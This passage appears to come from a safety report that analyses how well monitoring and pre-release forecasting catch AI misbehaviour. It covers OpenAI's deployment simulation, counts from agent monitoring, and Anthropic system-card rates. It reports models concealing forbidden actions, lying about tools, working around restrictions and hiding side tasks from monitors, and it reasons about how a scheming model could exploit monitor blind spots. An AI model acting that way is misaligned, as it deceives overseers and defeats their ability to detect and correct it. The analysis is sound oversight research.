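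These results may be too optimistic in other respects. The models in these experiments did not choose their mistakes, so another model happened to answer some of the same questions correctly. A deliberate attacker could choose attacks that resemble honest differences of approach. The questions also had known answers, so researchers could tell which side of a disagreement was right. When models disagree about an agent's work, the developer learns only which output to investigate, and someone still has to find out whether it was an attack.

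## Rates of misbehaviour reported from deployed systems

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures for how often their models misbehave in use. Most of these figures cover behaviour that the models do little to hide, such as inventing facts or working around an obstacle to finish a task. The published count for overt sabotage and long-running deception is usually zero. Developers can check forecasts of common misbehaviour against real use, but the reliability of a zero count depends on how well the monitor detects the behaviour.

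### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's researchers forecast the misbehaviour of a new model in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
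3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have an AI grader count the known kinds. Their share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations that people had with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it.

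Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for the model to recognise the test. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work in a fresh session and asked whether each came from a test. It answered yes for 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary evaluations, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It answered yes for 5.1% of replayed conversations, about the same as for real ones (5.4%). Replay should therefore greatly reduce *r*, the share of audited actions that the model recognises as tests, though perhaps not to zero. A scheming model would also have a reason to answer falsely.

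### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation's forecasts with those from a test OpenAI already used, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This test covers nine kinds of harmful content. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

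Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremist content. The models never produced any in response to these prompts, so the prompts predicted no change each time. When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows to 20 correct predictions out of 27 against 16 out of 27.

Forecasts of the actual rates varied more in quality. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

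| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted a large fall in this behaviour, but the real rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. According to the researchers, with a perfect copy of the real environment, no forecast would have been off by more than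 a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the simulation's forecasts. These forecasts were closer than a simple forecast of no change from the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but did no better on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance. The simulation's advantage was clearer for rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it came closer in 8 of 11 categories.

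The researchers registered their forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4. They revised them after the release, once they had improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. This is a stricter test than most safety forecasts face. However, it only covers behaviour that graders can recognise, and the same graders produce both the forecast and the "real" rate. If a grader misses nine-tenths of some behaviour both times, the forecast may still look perfect.

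### The smallest rate the audit could detect

After the release, the researchers also searched the 700,000 or so conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misalignment and found none. They had worked out in advance how common a new kind would have to be for this result to count against it. The answer was 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, and the derivation is in an appendix:

- Assume that the audit finds every new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least 10 times in the sample.
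- Assume that there are at most 10 new kinds.
- Allow a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each.
- At a rate of 0.00286%, a new kind appears 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and the chance that it appears fewer than 10 times is 0.5%.

The rule of three would give a limit of about 1 in 233,000 for the same sample. The study's threshold is nearly seven times higher because the study doesn't assume that an auditor would notice a single case. If the model in the running example attacked in one conversation in 100,000, it would make about seven attacks in this sample, with an 83% chance of fewer than 10. The audit might find them, but its result would not rule out attacks at this rate.

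The first assumption matters most. The evidence for it is one case, in which the audit picked out calculator hacking from simulated conversations with GPT-5.1. OpenAI already knew about this behaviour, and the researchers call the result limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common. If the audit needed to recognise 10 cases but recognised only a tenth of cases, the threshold would be about 1 in 3,500, and for attacks that it never recognises, there would be no threshold.

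### What the simulation could not see

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The researchers left out business customers, OpenAI's own staff, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), conversations with attached files, and software that calls the models directly. Agents do much of their work in these excluded settings, so the published rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave where an attack could do the most damage.

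The simulation also covers only the next reply, though longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. This is more reassuring for fabricated facts, which take one reply, than for plans that take many.

A separate experiment used an unreleased model to replay about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to coding agents. Another model simulated the results of its commands, because running them on live systems could have caused the harm that the researchers wanted to forecast. At first, a model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, once the simulator had the original code, a record of past commands and read-only access to some services. Realistic tests of agents therefore seem possible, although the experiment did not check its forecasts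 for the unreleased model against that model's later behaviour.

Simulations based on old conversations cannot reliably detect very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the detection limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The researchers suggest importance sampling, but add that it would still fail if the danger came from an ability of the new model that the old conversations never required.

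For some kinds of misalignment, the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers think this reasoning currently tends to reveal a model's intentions, but they warn that future models may leave out important steps or learn to obscure them.

People outside the company can try a weaker version of the method using public data. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons. An outside auditor could use this method to check a developer's claims about common misbehaviour, but at the attack rate in the running example, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain only one attack on average.

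### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published counts from a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. Over five months, the system examined tens of millions of *trajectories*, which are records of everything an agent did on a task. It found no cases at the highest level of severity and about 1,000 at a moderate level. Many of the moderate cases came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke misbehaviour.

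Dividing 1,000 by the number of trajectories would therefore overstate how often the agents misbehaved unprovoked. The red-teaming cases do show that the monitor can catch misbehaviour of that kind. But its sensitivity also depends on how many provoked cases it missed, which cannot be worked out from the number it found.

By then the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models, so this was untrusted monitoring. OpenAI also reviews a random sample of the traffic that its first screen does not flag, the standard remedy for selective labels.

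The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face is a different kind of evidence, because many OpenAI agents took part at once and their actions were neither rare nor isolated.

### What a count of zero supports

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's system examined 20 million trajectories and found no attacks. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack rate is 3/(20,000,000 × *s*), where *s* is the fraction of attacks the monitor detects. The last column of this table gives the probability, after the monitor finds nothing, that the agents attack in one trajectory in 100,000 rather than never, assuming the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand.

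| Sensitivity | Highest rate still possible | Probability that the agents attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 in 10 million | practically zero |
| 10% | 1.5 in 1 million | practically zero |
| 1% | 1.5 in 100,000 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.5 in 10,000 | 45% |
| 0% | no limit | 50% |

A very large number of trajectories can make up for a poor monitor, which is an advantage over an upfront audit. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be 200 attacks among the 20 million trajectories, and a monitor that caught 1% of attacks would find two on average. A monitor would normally find at least one of the 200 unless its miss rate was at least 98.5%.

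A scheming model, however, might be able to do that. The table assumes that each attack has its own independent chance of being caught, but if all the attacks were of one type the monitor doesn't recognise, it would miss them all. The developer would then be in the bottom row, where a count of zero has no effect on the probability. A developer who knows nothing about the monitor's sensitivity to hidden attacks can't rule out this case, so the count alone gives no upper limit on the rate of such attacks.

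The developer may have some idea of how likely the bottom row is. If there is a 10% chance that the monitor is blind to this model's attacks, and its sensitivity is otherwise 10%, finding nothing in 20 million trajectories reduces the probability that the agents attack from 50% to about 9%. Another 20 million clean trajectories would leave it at 9%, because the only remaining doubt is whether the monitor is blind to the attacks, and more of the same monitoring can't resolve that.

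Measuring what a monitor misses requires a test with known answers. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) compared three OpenAI models as judges of problem conversations, using a test set in which such conversations were more common than in real use. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, mainly because the stronger judges missed fewer problems. A count from an older monitor may therefore be lower partly because the monitor was weaker. The test set, drawn from real use and red-teaming, can measure sensitivity only to problems that someone had already identified.

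### Rates in Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities and safety, when they release or announce it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, puts figures on the early versions' rare attempts to cover things up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports on two configurations of one model that differ only in their safeguards. Both cards include rates from Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal use:

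| Model | Behaviour | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early versions | Forbidden action followed by an attempt to conceal it | under 0.001% of interactions |
| Mythos Preview, early versions | Clear cover-up | under 1 in a million coding transcripts |
| Mythos Preview, mostly early versions | Working around restrictions to finish a task | under 0.01% of completions |
| Mythos Preview, early versions | Clearly dishonest behaviour | under 0.0002% of completions |
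| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Working around restrictions to finish a task | under 0.01% of monitored completions |

A *completion* is a single output of the model, and a transcript may contain hundreds of them. If a transcript had 100 completions, one cover-up in a million transcripts would be one in 100 million completions. The rates in the table are therefore hard to compare with one another, and even harder to compare with OpenAI's. They are also upper limits only on what the monitoring found. If the monitoring caught only a tenth of the concealed actions, a reported rate of 0.001% would mean a real rate of 0.01%.

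Both cards also report that the monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, no *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test), and no strategic deception or evasion of oversight over a long period. These zeros are the figures most relevant to scheming, and the argument about blind spots applies fully to them. The September card gives a reason for caution, because in some tests the new model was better than earlier ones at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

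It is debatable whether the concealed actions count as attacks. Anthropic doesn't think a hidden goal lay behind them. However, it found features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion in the model's internal activations, and concluded that the model was aware its actions were deceptive. On that reading, the deception was deliberate but served a short-term aim. The rate of such behaviour doesn't measure how often a model with long-term hidden aims would attack.

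The rates cover only part of what the models did. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the monitors cover some kinds of internal traffic in full and only a sample of others, and a second stage of filtering leaves about 50 trajectories a week for people to review. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic later extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents, which suggests the earlier figures left some of that use out.

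### When the audit missed what monitoring found

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for 24 hours while several teams tested it, before allowing staff to use it widely as an agent. The teams found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Their audit did not find the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only later, in monitored use.

Anthropic gives several reasons for this. Many of the worst behaviours were rare, so the testers needed many transcripts to see them. The automated tests also did not imitate very long work sessions well, and the short deadline encouraged the testers to look for blatant failures. All of these reasons could apply even if the model hid nothing during testing. By September, Anthropic was describing some behaviours as too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of test sessions, which it regards as an inherent limitation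 of behavioural tests.

Monitoring found these cases, which is a point in its favour, and supplied some real examples. Internal use of Mythos Preview produced a few dozen significant incidents, even fewer than the 100 attacks in the running example. Nearly all involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic changed the model's training in response, so the final version produced hardly any further incidents.

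The detected examples may also be the ones that were easy to catch. According to Anthropic, its monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions, but these were never subtle and often failed. The detected cases would look the same whether the model made no subtle attempts or the monitoring missed them. A new monitor trained on these cases would have no examples of a model trying to stay hidden.
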